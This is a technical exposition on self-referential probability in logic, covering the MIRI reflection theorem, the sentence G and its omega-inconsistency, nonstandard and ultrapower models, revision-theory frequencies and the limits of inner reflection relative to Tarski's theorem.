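The second point is less reassuring than it sounds, because P(G) does not behave like a real number x picked at random between 0 and 1. Each exact value of x has probability 0, but the probability that x is at most 1 − 1/n is 1 − 1/n, which approaches 1 as n grows, so numeral additivity holds for these statements. The probability that P(G) is at most 1 − 1/n is 0 for every n. All the probability lies above every 1 − 1/n and below 1, where there are no real numbers.

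Christiano's first point is correct about the size of the numerical error, but the error about G's truth is as large as it can be. The paper's introduction, as excerpted by MIRI, states that very little is lost by letting some sentences have probabilities between 0 and 1. That describes W well enough, but the loss with G is of another kind, since G has probability 1 and is false.

ℙ also cannot correct the error by learning in the usual way, which is to condition on evidence by keeping only the models where the evidence is true and rescaling their weights. Conditioning on evidence with positive probability leaves the probability of G at 1. The fact that would correct the error, P(G) = 1, has probability 0, so the usual formula does not allow conditioning on it. A commenter on *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* expected conditioning on observations about the assignment to work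 well enough "as long as the distribution doesn't dogmatically believe falsehoods about itself". Strictly speaking, G is such a falsehood, though a very small one if only the numerical value of P(G) matters.

### How far the false certainties reach

ℙ assigns probability 1 to every simple strict inequality between P(φ) and a rational number that is true when we read P as ℙ. It also assigns probability 1 to some false ones, such as P(G) < 1. Every weak inequality of this kind with probability 1 is true, but some true ones have lower probability, such as P(G) ≥ 1, which has probability 0.

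One of the commenters on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* called the surplus of strict inequalities a "glut", logicians' term for a theory counting too many sentences as true. One of the paper's authors agreed that there was an infinitesimal glut or gap, and thought this was another way to see why the construction works. Too many strict inequalities alone would lead to contradictions, but they can be consistent if there are also too few weak ones. For example, the negation of P(G) < 1 is P(G) ≥ 1, so ℙ can assign probability 1 to the false strict inequality only by assigning probability 0 to the true weak one.

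The omega-inconsistency need not affect sentences without P. If the base theory is the set of all true sentences of arithmetic, ℙ gives every false sentence without P probability 0. Every sentence without P that has probability 1 is therefore true, even though the set of all sentences with probability 1 is omega-inconsistent.

PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" is a worse case, because it proves a false sentence about ordinary numbers. A closer comparison is the theory that adds to PA a name c for an infinitely large number. That theory proves that some number equals c, but also proves of each standard number that it does not equal c, so it is omega-inconsistent. Any one proof uses only finitely many of the axioms about c, and some ordinary number satisfies all of those, so the theory proves no sentence without c that PA doesn't already prove. The difference between 1 and P(G) plays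 a similar role to 1/c.

There is no such guarantee when the base theory is PA. PA together with "PA is inconsistent" is a consistent theory, so the existence theorem applies to it too, and the resulting ℙ assigns probability 1 to a false sentence of arithmetic. But approximate reflection doesn't require this, since an assignment over true arithmetic is also an assignment over PA.

The protection for arithmetic depends on P being a new symbol. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* constructs an assignment that is definable by a formula of arithmetic and satisfies approximate reflection for that formula. A computer could calculate its values with an oracle for the halting problem, a source of correct answers about which programs eventually stop. If we replace P with the formula, G becomes an ordinary sentence of arithmetic. By the elimination argument, the assignment still gives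 G probability 1, even though G is false. Choosing true arithmetic as the base theory can't fix this, because "has probability 1" would then define arithmetical truth within arithmetic, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

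## Why does no standard model get positive probability, and what takes its place?

The sentence G, which is equivalent to P(G) < 1, rules out all the standard models together, which tickli's splitting argument could not do.

### The theorem on standard theories

The sentences true in a model form a complete theory, which is called standard if the model is standard. In a standard model, P describes an actual function f from sentences to real numbers between 0 and 1, though f need not obey the probability axioms. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that if ℙ is coherent, satisfies approximate reflection and is certain of a theory extending PA, then every set of standard theories has probability 0. The paper credits this result to Benya.

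We already know that ℙ assigns probability 1 to P(G) < 1 and, for each standard positive n, to P(G) > 1 − 1/n. Let E be the set of complete theories that contain all these sentences. There are countably many of these sentences, so E has probability 1 by countable additivity.

If E contained a standard theory, that theory's function f would assign G a real number below 1 but above 1 − 1/n for every n. No such real number exists, so every standard theory lies outside E, and the theories outside E have total probability 0.

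This argument works for all functions f at once. It excludes even the model in which P is interpreted as ℙ itself, so the complete and correct description of ℙ belongs to a set of theories to which ℙ assigns probability 0.

At the end, the published proof mistakenly replaces theories that contain P(G) > 1 − ε for each positive rational ε with theories that prove the single sentence "for every ε > 0, P(G) > 1 − ε". The first set of theories has probability 1, but the second has probability 0, because "every ε" includes the infinitesimal 1 − P(G). The theorem still holds because its proof needs only the separate sentences, one for each standard ε.

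### Where countable additivity comes from

The proof relies on countable additivity, though the coherence conditions mention only one or two sentences at a time. ℙ violates numeral additivity for G by the largest possible amount. This is not a failure of countable additivity, although it looks like one, and *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Ng and colleagues, 2012) shows why.

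Let [φ] be the set of complete theories that contain φ. Because ℙ is coherent, it is finitely additive on these sets. Countable additivity could then fail only if some decreasing sequence [φ₁] ⊇ [φ₂] ⊇ [φ₃] ⊇ … had an empty intersection while the probabilities ℙ(φₙ) stayed above some positive number.

Compactness rules this out. If none of the sets is empty, each φₙ has a model. Since φₙ implies all the earlier sentences, any finite number of the sentences are true together in some model. By compactness, some model makes them all true, and its theory belongs to every set in the sequence. So if the sets have no theory in common, one of them must be empty, and its probability is 0. Carathéodory's extension theorem then extends the probabilities in exactly one way to all the sets built from the sets [φ] by countable unions, countable intersections and complements.

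Hutter and colleagues prove this for a higher-order logic but note that most of their work carries over to any logic with compactness. So countable additivity already follows for a lottery over all complete theories, and we can't give it up to avoid nonstandard models.

Let F(n) again be "n is positive and P(G) ≤ 1 − 1/n". Each of the sets [F(0)], [F(1)], [F(2)] and so on has probability 0, so by countable additivity their union does too. Numeral additivity would require [some n has F] to have probability 0 as well. But that set also includes the theories that contain "some n has F" and the negation of F(n) for every standard number n. The set of these additional theories has probability 1.

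For any property, the gap in numeral additivity is the probability of the corresponding extra theories. Since there are countably many properties, numeral additivity holds for all of them exactly when their extra theories together have probability 0. Hutter and colleagues prove a general version, where the remaining models are those in which every true claim of the form "something has F" has an example with a name in the language. In arithmetic, the names are 0, 1, 2 and so on, so numeral additivity means that the numbers are standard with probability 1.

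A coherent assignment can give positive probability to individual standard models. Hutter and colleagues list the sentences that have a model of the required kind, choose one such model for each, and give the i-th model weight 1/(i(i + 1)), so that the weights add up to 1. If we do the same with standard models of PA, interpreting P in any way we like, we get such an assignment, and it also satisfies numeral additivity. But it cannot satisfy approximate reflection if the models interpret P as an actual function.

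Numeral additivity also matters for learning. Hutter and colleagues show that checking more and more instances of a generalisation raises its probability towards 1 exactly when the generalisation starts with positive probability and numeral additivity holds for it. The generalisation "P(G) > 1 − 1/n for every positive n" meets neither condition. ℙ already assigns probability 1 to every instance, so checking them leaves the generalisation at 0.

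### The same probabilities over standard theories

We could instead require standard theories and accept weaker additivity. Let T₀ be the set of sentences that belong to every standard theory, and let ℙ be a coherent assignment that gives every sentence in T₀ probability 1 and satisfies approximate reflection.

The 2013 theorem doesn't guarantee that such an ℙ exists, because some sentences in T₀ contain P. A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* proposed an extension that covers this case. It requires T₀ to be consistent with the interval statements for each coherent assignment. T₀ meets this requirement because we can take a standard model and interpret P as that assignment.

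For each sentence φ, let N(φ) be the set of standard theories that contain φ, and define its measure μ by

μ(N(φ)) = ℙ(φ).

We have to check that this is well defined, because two different sentences φ and ψ may pick out the same set. The published proof relies on the claim that φ ↔ ψ is then logically valid, which is not true in general. For example, "0 = 0" and "PA is consistent" both belong to every standard theory, but PA cannot prove their equivalence, so it is not logically valid.

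The repair is to use T₀ instead of logical validity. If N(φ) = N(ψ), every standard theory contains either both sentences or neither, so it contains φ ↔ ψ. The equivalence therefore belongs to T₀ and has probability 1 under ℙ, so ℙ(φ) = ℙ(ψ).

The proof that μ is finitely additive needs the same repair. If no standard theory contains both φ and ψ, then T₀ contains ¬(φ ∧ ψ), so ℙ(φ ∨ ψ) = ℙ(φ) + ℙ(ψ). Approximate reflection carries over directly. If μ(N(φ)) lies strictly between a and b, then the standard theories that place P(φ) strictly between a and b have measure 1.

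So any finite number of sentences to which ℙ assigns probability 1 are true together in some standard model, because the set of standard models in which they all hold has measure 1 and the empty set has measure 0. For instance, P(G) < 1 and P(G) > 0.999999 are both true if f(G) = 0.9999999. A proof uses only finitely many premises, so nothing we prove from these sentences depends on nonstandard numbers.

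But every standard theory lacks at least one of the certainties about G, and the theories that lack any particular one have measure 0. So countably many sets of measure 0 cover a space of measure 1. The compactness argument doesn't apply here because we have removed the nonstandard theories it relies on.

A similar thing happens if we pick a natural number at random without favouring any. With probability 1 the number is greater than 10, and also greater than a million, but no number is greater than every natural number. Such a choice requires a probability that is finitely but not countably additive.

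*Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* concludes that the nonstandard models are a direct result of requiring countable additivity. That is correct, but the requirement does not cause the omega-inconsistency. μ changes what the probabilities are spread over but gives every sentence the same probability as before, so the sentences with probability 1 form the same omega-inconsistent set.

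Researchers disagree about whether finite additivity is enough. Campbell-Moore, Horsten and Leitgeb (2018), in *Probability for the Revision Theory of Truth*, report that many mathematicians would not call a merely finitely additive account a theory of probability, while philosophers often accept one. All three think an account of self-reference should have a rule connecting the probability of "some n has F" to the probabilities of F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on, but μ has no such rule.

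### Nonstandard models as limits of standard ones

We can also keep the nonstandard models and interpret them, as the mathematician Benja Fallenstein did under the name Benya in the comments on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*. In Fallenstein's picture, one of the possible nonstandard models is the true one, and ℙ(φ) is the standard part of P(φ) in that model, meaning the real number that differs from P(φ) by at most an infinitesimal.

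The relation between ℙ and P follows without an extra assumption. ℙ assigns probability 1 to each of countably many interval statements, so a model drawn from ℙ satisfies them all with probability 1. In any such model, the standard part of P(φ) is ℙ(φ) for every sentence φ. These models differ only in the infinitesimal errors and whatever depends on them, such as whether W is true.

It is less clear how a nonstandard model could be true of the real world. Fallenstein imagined an agent computing an endless sequence of approximations P₁, P₂, P₃, … to ℙ. Each stage gives a standard model in which P is interpreted as Pᵢ. The true model is then an ultrapower, which combines all the stages into one.

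To build an ultrapower we need an ultrafilter, a rule that classifies every set of stages as large or small. It has to obey these conditions:

- the set of all stages is large;
- any set that includes a large set is large;
- the overlap of two large sets is large;
- for any set of stages, either the set or its complement is large, but not both.

We also want the ultrafilter to be free, meaning that every finite set is small. An element of the ultrapower is a sequence with one entry for each stage, and two sequences count as the same element if they agree at a large set of stages. By Łoś's theorem, a sentence is true in the ultrapower exactly when it is true at a large set of stages.

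For example, the sequence 1, 2, 3, … is an infinitely large number. It exceeds 1,000 after the first 1,000 stages, and it eventually exceeds every other standard number too. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … is an infinitesimal.

Fallenstein called the idea "rather handwavy" and did not know whether formalizing it would be useful, but we can formalize much of it using μ. Suppose ℙ is certain of T₀, and list its certainties as c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on. For each i, some standard model satisfies c₁ to cᵢ, and we let Pᵢ be that model's function. Each cᵢ is true in every model from the i-th onwards, and therefore in the ultrapower. The interval statements are among the certainties, so Pᵢ(φ) converges to ℙ(φ) for every φ.

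So there is a nonstandard model that satisfies every sentence to which ℙ assigns probability 1 and is the limit of standard models. This construction lacks Fallenstein's agent, since no program can list those sentences.

### A toy sequence for W

The sentence W is equivalent to P(W) < 0.3. Let Pᵢ(W) differ from 0.3 by 1/(10i), and in each block of ten stages let it be below 0.3 at the first three and above 0.3 at the other seven. The sequence starts 0.2, 0.25, 0.267, 0.325. It is 0.301 at stage 100 and just over 0.299 at stage 101.

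W is true at exactly the stages where Pᵢ(W) is below 0.3, which make up 30% of all stages. The values Pᵢ(W) also converge to 0.3. Both figures match ℙ(W).

For any standard n, "P(W) is within 1/n of 0.3" is false at only finitely many stages, so it is true in the ultrapower whichever free ultrafilter we use. W itself keeps switching between true and false. It is true in the ultrapower if the ultrafilter contains the set of stages where W is true, and false otherwise. Some free ultrafilters contain that set and others don't, so the sequence alone doesn't determine W's truth value in the ultrapower.

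A single ultrapower therefore cannot represent a 30% chance that W is true, but a lottery over ultrafilters could. We choose one of the ten positions in a block at random, then use a free ultrafilter that contains the set of stages in that position. W is true for three of the ten positions, which gives the 30% chance.

The choice of ultrafilter is the arbitrary part of Fallenstein's picture. He admitted that he still needed a free ultrafilter "falling out of the sky". The axiom of choice implies that free ultrafilters exist but doesn't provide an example. If a sentence is true at all but finitely many stages, or false at all but finitely many, its truth value is the same for every free ultrafilter. Otherwise, its truth value depends on which one is chosen.

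### Using past frequencies as probabilities

We stipulated the 30% in the toy sequence. In a thesis extending an idea of Hannes Leitgeb's, Campbell-Moore considers setting the probabilities at each stage by how often sentences were true at earlier stages. In a simple version, Pᵢ(φ) is the fraction of earlier stages at which φ was true, and every probability is 0 at stage 1.

W is true at stage 1, since the fraction starts at 0, which is below 0.3. The fraction is 1, 1/2 and 1/3 at the next three stages, so W is false at all of them. At stage 5 the fraction is 1/4, so W is true again, and it is next true at stages 8, 12, 15 and 18. W is true whenever the fraction is below 0.3, which raises the fraction, and false otherwise, which lowers it. After i stages, the fraction is within 0.7/i of 0.3.

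G is true at stage 1 as well. At stage 2 the fraction is 1, so G is false. That one failure keeps the fraction below 1, so G is true at every later stage, while the fraction rises through 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on towards 1. In the ultrapower, G is true and P(G) is below 1 by an infinitesimal. This gives a natural reading of ℙ's false certainty, in which G is true of every approximation after stage 2 and false only of the limit.

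For H, which is equivalent to P(H) > 0.3, the result depends on the starting value. If we start at 0, H is false at every stage and the fraction stays at 0. If we start above 0.3, H is true at every stage and the fraction is 1 from then on. Approximate reflection allows three values for P(H), and 0 and 1 are two of them.

If the fractions converged for every sentence, their limits would satisfy approximate reflection. For example, if the fraction for φ converges to 0.6, then "0.59 < P(φ) < 0.61" is true at all but finitely many stages, so the fraction for that statement converges to 1. The same holds for any other interval around the limit.

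For some sentences, the fraction of stages at which they are true never converges. Campbell-Moore and colleagues describe a sentence about truth that changes its truth value at stages 3, 9, 27, 81 and so on. Each run of stages with the same truth value is about twice as long as all the earlier runs together, so the fraction of true stages repeatedly rises to at least 2/3 and falls to at most 1/3.

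We can build a similar sentence about P because we can recover the stage number i from P(G). From stage 3 onwards, P(G) is 1 − 1/(i − 1), so 1/(1 − P(G)) is i − 1. Let K be the sentence that the largest power of 3 not exceeding 1/(1 − P(G)) has an even exponent. K then changes its truth value each time i − 1 reaches a new power of 3, so its fraction never converges.

A free ultrafilter still gives K a value, the number that the fraction is close to at a set of stages that is large in the ultrafilter's sense. But the fraction is close to that number at only a small share of all stages, so the statement that P(K) lies in a narrow interval around it gets a probability well below 1. Approximate reflection therefore fails for K, whichever free ultrafilter is used. The frequency rule gives the right values for W and G, but it can't replace the fixed-point proof, which covers every sentence.

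### Probabilities from revision sequences

Campbell-Moore and colleagues apply ultrafilters to truth in detail. They start from Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap's revision theory of truth, which begins with a guess about which sentences are true and revises it repeatedly. A sentence counts as true in the next guess if and only if it holds under the current one. The liar switches between true and false at every revision, so it has probability 1/2 in Leitgeb's earlier work, which used frequencies over the finite stages.

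Although every stage is a standard model, these frequencies can violate numeral additivity. Suppose the first guess, at stage 0, is that no sentence is true. Let t₁ be "'0 = 0' is true", let t₂ be "t₁ is true", and so on. Each tₙ holds from stage n onwards, so its frequency converges to 1. But at every finite stage, some tₙ fails. "Some tₙ fails" therefore has probability 1, even though "tₙ fails" has probability 0 for each n. This is the same pattern as for G, but here it comes from an infinite sequence of standard models.

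Campbell-Moore and colleagues deal with this case by continuing past the finite stages. The first stage after them keeps the truths that have settled by then, so every tₙ holds there, and more stages follow. Since we cannot count up to an infinite stage, they take finite samples of stages and calculate how often a sentence is true in each sample. The ultrafilter now applies to collections of samples and determines when enough samples agree.

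They propose two kinds of probability. A sentence has real-valued probability r if, for every n, enough samples have a frequency within 1/n of r. Its nonstandard probability is the number the ultrapower construction produces from all the sample frequencies. The real-valued probability is the standard part of the nonstandard one, as ℙ(φ) is the standard part of P(φ) in Fallenstein's picture.

The real-valued probabilities are finitely additive but can violate numeral additivity. The nonstandard probabilities satisfy a much stronger rule, which covers any infinite family of mutually exclusive events, but some of their values are infinitesimal.

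Both kinds depend on the ultrafilter, and a badly chosen one can give useless results. If a single stage is enough for a sample, every probability is 0 or 1. If the ultrafilter favours samples from stages where the liar is true, the liar's probability is 1. Campbell-Moore and colleagues therefore consider ultrafilters that favour samples of long runs of consecutive stages. The sentence "φ is true" has the same sequence of truth values as φ, one stage later. Over a run of k stages, the two frequencies differ by at most 1/k, so φ and "φ is true" have the same real-valued probability. The liar is equivalent to the denial of its own truth, so its probability must be 1/2.

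Other reasonable conditions conflict. We might want every stage to count, but we might also want to ignore the early stages, which still misjudge sentences like "every tₙ holds". Campbell-Moore and colleagues show that we can ignore the stages before a chosen point and count all the rest. These conditions narrow the choice of ultrafilter but still leave more than one.

They also sketch an extension to self-referential probability. At each stage, a symbol for probability would stand for the probabilities obtained from the stages so far, and one ultrafilter would be enough for the whole sequence. They leave the details for later work. Campbell-Moore's thesis had already developed a revision theory of probability that keeps classical logic and the usual probability axioms. The drawback she names is that the theory yields a sequence of interpretations, and it is hard to justify calling any one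 of them correct.

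## How much can the system say about its own probabilities?

Inner reflection is approximate reflection written inside the formal language, as a sentence about P:

for every sentence φ and all rational a and b, if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

Gödel codes let the language quantify over sentences, so inner reflection can be written as a single sentence, and ℙ must assign it a probability. ℙ assigns probability 0 to the conjunction of inner reflection and the claim that P is coherent.

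### Why inner reflection gets probability 0

Let "P is coherent" be the formal sentence stating that P satisfies the three coherence conditions and gives probability 1 to every axiom of the base theory T.

In any model where P is coherent and obeys inner reflection, P(G) is exactly 1. If P(G) were less than 1, it would lie strictly between −1 and 1, so by inner reflection P would assign probability 1 to "−1 < P(G) < 1". T proves that this statement implies G, so by coherence P(G) would be 1, a contradiction. Since G is equivalent to P(G) < 1, G is false in any such model.

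But ℙ(G) = 1, so the models in which G is false have total weight 0. ℙ therefore gives probability 0 to "P is coherent and obeys inner reflection".

The clause about the axioms of T is necessary for the argument. Without it, P might give the equivalence between G and P(G) < 1 a probability infinitesimally below 1, and P(G) could then also be below 1.

The Alignment Forum post that published this result gives a slightly longer proof. It assumes that the combined statement has positive probability and constructs a self-referential sentence. Inner reflection and coherence restrict that sentence's inner probability, and approximate reflection then gives a contradiction. The proof using G is shorter because we have already used approximate reflection to find ℙ(G).

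An earlier result had shown only that no coherent ℙ can satisfy both reflection principles. The post's author, with Christiano and Fallenstein, had hoped to build a logic that gives its own reflection principle a small positive probability and gains reflective power by repeated conditioning. The stronger version rules this out because it shows that the probability must be 0.

Inner reflection by itself has probability 0 for any ℙ that satisfies approximate reflection and is certain that P is coherent. The post mentions without proof that such an ℙ exists. This follows from the extended existence theorem, which allows axioms about P, as long as T has a suitable standard model. If we interpret P in that model as any coherent assignment that is certain of T, "P is coherent" is true, so it is consistent with that assignment's interval statements.

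The post also remarks, again without proof, that an assignment can give probability 1 to inner reflection and to P's coherence if it doesn't have to satisfy approximate reflection. One example is the assignment A, which gives probability 1 to every sentence true in the standard model where P is interpreted as ℙ. In that model, inner reflection means that ℙ satisfies approximate reflection. This is true, so A gives inner reflection probability 1, but the sentences about P that A gives probability 1 describe ℙ rather than A.

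### Instances and the general law

In the comments on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Christiano told Armstrong that each instance of reflection is true and has probability 1, while the universal statement is also true but has probability 0. This sounds like the pattern of omega-inconsistency, but Fallenstein explained in the same thread that the instances here are the reflection axioms, such as 0.59 < P(φ) < 0.61 when ℙ(φ) is 0.6.

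The instance of inner reflection for G and the interval from −1 to 1 is the sentence "if −1 < P(G) < 1, then P(−1 < P(G) < 1) = 1". If ℙ assigns probability 1 to P being coherent, it assigns probability 0 to this sentence, because our proof used no other instance of inner reflection. So inner reflection already fails for an ordinary sentence and two ordinary numbers, and we don't need nonstandard instances to explain why the general law fails.

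### Introspection as an axiom

The minimal theory in *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* includes necessitation and conflicts with principles much simpler than inner reflection. For each of four principles, the table shows whether the theory can consistently take it as an extra axiom and whether it is true if we read P as ℙ.

| Principle, for every φ | Consistent as an extra axiom? | True of ℙ? |
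|---|---|---|
| If P(φ) = 1, then P(P(φ) = 1) = 1 | No | No, G is a counterexample |
| If P(P(φ) = 1) = 1, then P(φ) = 1 | Yes | Yes |
| If P(φ) < 1, then P(P(φ) < 1) = 1 | No | Yes |
| If P(P(φ) < 1) = 1, then P(φ) < 1 | No | No, G is a counterexample |

The principle "if P(φ) < 1, then P(P(φ) < 1) = 1" is true of ℙ, but adding it as an axiom makes the theory inconsistent. The theory then proves P(G) = 1 by the argument we used for inner reflection, and therefore proves that G is false. Necessitation gives the negation of G probability 1, so P(G) = 0, which contradicts P(G) = 1.

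Without necessitation the last step is unavailable, and the principle can be true. The paper makes the same point about "if P(φ) = 1, then P(P(φ) = 1) = 1". The proof that this principle is inconsistent as an axiom applies necessitation to the principle itself, so it doesn't rule out a model of the minimal theory in which the principle is true.

A theory of this kind can't even prove that everything it proves has probability 1. The theory proves that 0 = 1 is false, so by necessitation it proves P(0 = 1) = 0. If it also proved that everything it proves has probability 1, it could conclude that it doesn't prove 0 = 1. That would be a proof of its own consistency, which by Gödel's second theorem only an inconsistent theory can give. For the same reason, our definition of "P is coherent" mentions the axioms of T but is not one of them.

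Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle he thought uncontroversial, that your probability for φ, conditional on that probability being a, should be a. The minimal theory can't include this as an axiom either. Campbell-Moore showed that a version with closed intervals is inconsistent with the minimal theory, and that version also fails for ℙ. The sentence W, which is equivalent to P(W) < 0.3, is a counterexample. The statement P(W) ≥ 0.3 has probability 0.7, and W is false whenever it holds. The probability of W given P(W) ≥ 0.3 is therefore 0, but the principle requires at least 0.3.

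Campbell-Moore thinks the usual wording of introspection principles is at fault. Following Johannes Stern's work on necessity, she argues that the principles should use a truth predicate to quote and unquote sentences. Introspection then applies to claims about probability that are true in her semantics, where some sentences have no truth value.

### Leaving a margin inside the language

The 2013 paper left open whether a weaker principle could be both true of ℙ and certain for ℙ while still capturing what is interesting about reflection, according to Soares's walkthrough. A natural attempt is to leave a margin for error inside the language too. A commenter on the impossibility post proposed fixing a rational ε > 0 and requiring only

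if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a − ε < P(φ) < b + ε) = 1.

Approximate reflection doesn't guarantee this because of the exact "= 1" at the end. If ℙ assigns a statement probability 1, it follows only that P assigns it more than 1 − 1/n for each standard n. A reply replaced "= 1" with "> 1 − ε" and proved that ℙ assigns probability 1 to every instance of the weakened version.

To prove this, suppose some instance had probability below 1. Then ℙ would assign positive probability to both a < P(φ) < b and P("a − ε < P(φ) < b + ε") ≤ 1 − ε holding together. By the contrapositive of approximate reflection, a ≤ ℙ(φ) ≤ b, so ℙ(φ) lies strictly between a − ε and b + ε. Approximate reflection then implies that ℙ assigns probability 1 to "a − ε < P(φ) < b + ε". Applied again to that statement, it implies that ℙ also assigns probability 1 to P("a − ε < P(φ) < b + ε") > 1 − ε, which contradicts the supposition.

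So the instance for each sentence φ and all rational a, b and ε, with ε > 0, is certain. The next step would be to turn the instances into a general law.

If we quantify over everything, including ε, G again gives a contradiction. Suppose P(G) < 1 in a model where P is coherent and obeys this law. Choose a rational b between P(G) and 1, and let ε = 1 − b, so that b + ε = 1. The law then implies that P assigns "P(G) < 1" a probability greater than 1 − ε, which is b. By coherence, P(G) is also greater than b, but we chose b to be greater than P(G). So in any such model P(G) = 1 and G is false, and ℙ assigns probability 0 to P being coherent and obeying the law.

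If ℙ assigns probability 1 to P being coherent, it also assigns probability 1 to each standard instance of the general law and to the law's negation. This is the pattern of omega-inconsistency. In models drawn from ℙ, P(G) is infinitesimally below 1, so the ε in the argument is also infinitesimal, and no standard ε creates a problem for G.

That leaves the law with one fixed standard ε, say 0.01, quantified over all φ, a and b. In the replies, Fallenstein thought Christiano had a proof that this is impossible for small enough ε, but couldn't remember the details. Christiano then sketched the idea, saying he thought one could build a suitable liar sentence from a Lipschitz function with no approximate fixed point, meaning no input that the function moves only slightly. A Lipschitz function's output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input.

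With finitely many probabilities, a continuous function that sends lists of values between 0 and 1 to other such lists always has a fixed point. With infinitely many this can fail. Take the infinite sequences of numbers between 0 and 1 that tend to 0, and a function that doubles every entry, replaces anything above 1 by 1, and then puts a 1 in front:

(x₀, x₁, x₂, …) ↦ (1, 2x₀, 2x₁, …), with each entry capped at 1.

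The output also tends to 0. Suppose some sequence differed from its output by at most 0.1 at every position. Then x₀ would be at least 0.9, so the next entry of the output would be 1, and x₁ would also be at least 0.9. By induction, every entry would be at least 0.9, and the sequence would not tend to 0. Yet a thousand 1s followed by 0s matches its output at every position except one, and we can move that position as far out as we like by adding more 1s.

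The example shows how one can control any finite number of values without controlling all of them, although it isn't Christiano's construction. Approximate reflection controls each sentence separately, whereas a law with a fixed ε has to hold for every sentence in the model at once, including those with nonstandard codes.

Christiano asked for someone to check the idea and write it up, and warned that it might rule out only a slightly stronger principle. The impossibility result for a fixed ε is therefore a sketch, unlike those for exact inner reflection and for the law quantified over all ε. Another commenter asked whether ε could vary with the sentence. The reply was that this might work, but there was no obvious rule for choosing ε.

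### Does Tarski's theorem come back?

MIRI announced the 2013 result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. One of the first commenters on Yudkowsky's announcement objected that the new theorem "might sneakily introduce a meta-language" (a language for talking about another language), and that this was what solved the problem. The commenter complained that nobody had shown ℙ to be definable in the language it assigns probabilities to. The commenter also pointed out, in the same comment, the misprint that made the theorem trivial, and the replies discussed the misprint but not definability.

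In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) call a probability function arithmetically definable if a formula of arithmetic defines rational approximations to its values, accurate to within 2⁻ⁿ for each n. They prove that no such function gives probability 1 to all the truths of arithmetic and 0 to the falsehoods, since its formula would then define arithmetical truth. This result covers only functions that assign those probabilities, so it would be too strong to say that ℙ is never definable.

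An older proposal by Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir avoids this by requiring definability only on simple empirical sentences. Mercier and colleagues find this unsatisfying because arithmetic was included in order to assign probabilities to richer sentences. They prefer to require certainty only about what is provable, and show that some probability functions are then arithmetically definable, though none is computable. The limit-computable assignment described earlier is also definable, and it satisfies approximate reflection.

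So a formula can define ℙ, but ℙ can't be exactly right about what the formula defines. Let Q be any symbol or formula intended to stand for ℙ, and suppose ℙ is certain of Q(φ) < 1 whenever ℙ(φ) is below 1, and certain of Q(φ) = 1 whenever ℙ(φ) is 1. Then a sentence X equivalent to Q(X) < 1 has no possible probability, because if ℙ(X) is below 1 it must be 1, and if it is 1 it must be 0. The same argument applies to π under perfect self-knowledge.

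We could avoid the contradiction by letting Q apply only to sentences that don't contain Q, but exact statements about the probabilities of sentences that do contain Q would then need another symbol. The result is Tarski's hierarchy with exact probability in place of truth.

### Why the language has no word for "standard"

On Fallenstein's reading, ℙ(φ) is the standard part of P(φ), the real number infinitesimally close to it. So if the language had a symbol for the standard part of P, and ℙ assigned probability 1 to the statements giving that symbol's exact values, the symbol could replace Q and would lead to the same contradiction.

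We don't even need the standard part. A predicate for being a standard number would be enough. Suppose the language has a formula St(n), and ℙ is certain of St(0), St(1), St(2) and so on. Let V be equivalent to

for some positive n with St(n), P(V) < 1 − 1/n.

On the intended reading, V states that P(V) is below 1 by more than an infinitesimal.

If ℙ(V) were below 1, it would be below 1 − 1/n for some standard n. ℙ would then assign probability 1 to both P(V) < 1 − 1/n and St(n), and therefore to V, which is a contradiction. Hence ℙ(V) = 1. By approximate reflection, for each standard positive n, ℙ also assigns probability 1 to P(V) > 1 − 1/n.

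With probability 1, then, the model drawn contains some n that satisfies St(n) and P(V) < 1 − 1/n. This n can't be standard, so St is true of an infinitely large number. The same argument works for every formula φ of the language, with or without P. If ℙ assigns probability 1 to φ(n) for each standard n, then with probability 1 φ also holds of some nonstandard number.

If St could define exactly the numbers we call "standard", V would be false in every model of positive weight and ℙ(V) would be 0, contradicting ℙ(V) = 1. The construction remains consistent because no formula available to ℙ can separate finite from infinite numbers exactly as we do. We made that distinction in the metalanguage when we said that P is accurate to within an infinitesimal.

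The objection about a hidden metalanguage is therefore partly right, because the explanation of how P relates to ℙ has to remain outside the language. But P itself belongs to the language, applies to every sentence in it, and comes with infinitely many correct interval statements.

### Gluts and gaps

The researcher Abram Demski raised a different worry, also in the comments on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*. Tarski's paradox comes from requiring, for every sentence φ, that φ holds if and only if "φ is true" holds. Many theories of truth keep only one direction of this equivalence. Theories that keep "if φ, then φ is true" tend to have gluts, and theories that keep "if φ is true, then φ" tend to have gaps, meaning they count too few sentences as true.

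Approximate reflection is also a one-way principle, and to Demski it looked like half of a glut theory. He would judge such a theory by how much of the other half it could recover, and at first he saw nothing in the paper that recovered any. One of the paper's authors replied that the contrapositive recovers the other half for weak inequalities. Demski then concluded that the glut lay in the extra strict inequalities described earlier, and that we have to read them as weak when we apply them to ℙ.

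We can answer Demski's question for a larger class of sentences. If a condition on finitely many probabilities, such as P(φ) + P(ψ) < 1.2, is true of ℙ, it remains true when the two values change slightly, because the inequality is strict. ℙ assigns probability 1 to both values lying in intervals narrow enough to guarantee the condition, so it also assigns probability 1 to the condition. With "≤" in place of "<", the condition is true of ℙ whenever ℙ assigns it positive probability. If the condition were false, the actual sum would be above 1.2, and ℙ would assign probability 1 to that.

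So for simple comparisons of this kind, ℙ can be wrong only when the true values are exactly on the boundary. G is such a case because its probability is exactly 1.

A commenter said that an infinitesimal error would be satisfying if we knew that nothing better was possible. Two obvious ways to remove the boundary cases are ruled out. The "if and only if" version is contradictory, as we have already seen. Closed intervals, which were tried "a fair bit" without luck, can't work either. Suppose that a ≤ ℙ(φ) ≤ b always made ℙ certain that a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b. If ℙ(W) were 0.3 or more, we could take a = 0.3, and ℙ would be certain that P(W) ≥ 0.3. It would then be certain that W is false, so ℙ(W) would be 0, a contradiction. If ℙ(W) were below 0.3, we could choose b below 0.3 as well, and ℙ would be certain that W is true, so ℙ(W) would be 1, which is also a contradiction.

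### Is any finite precision enough?

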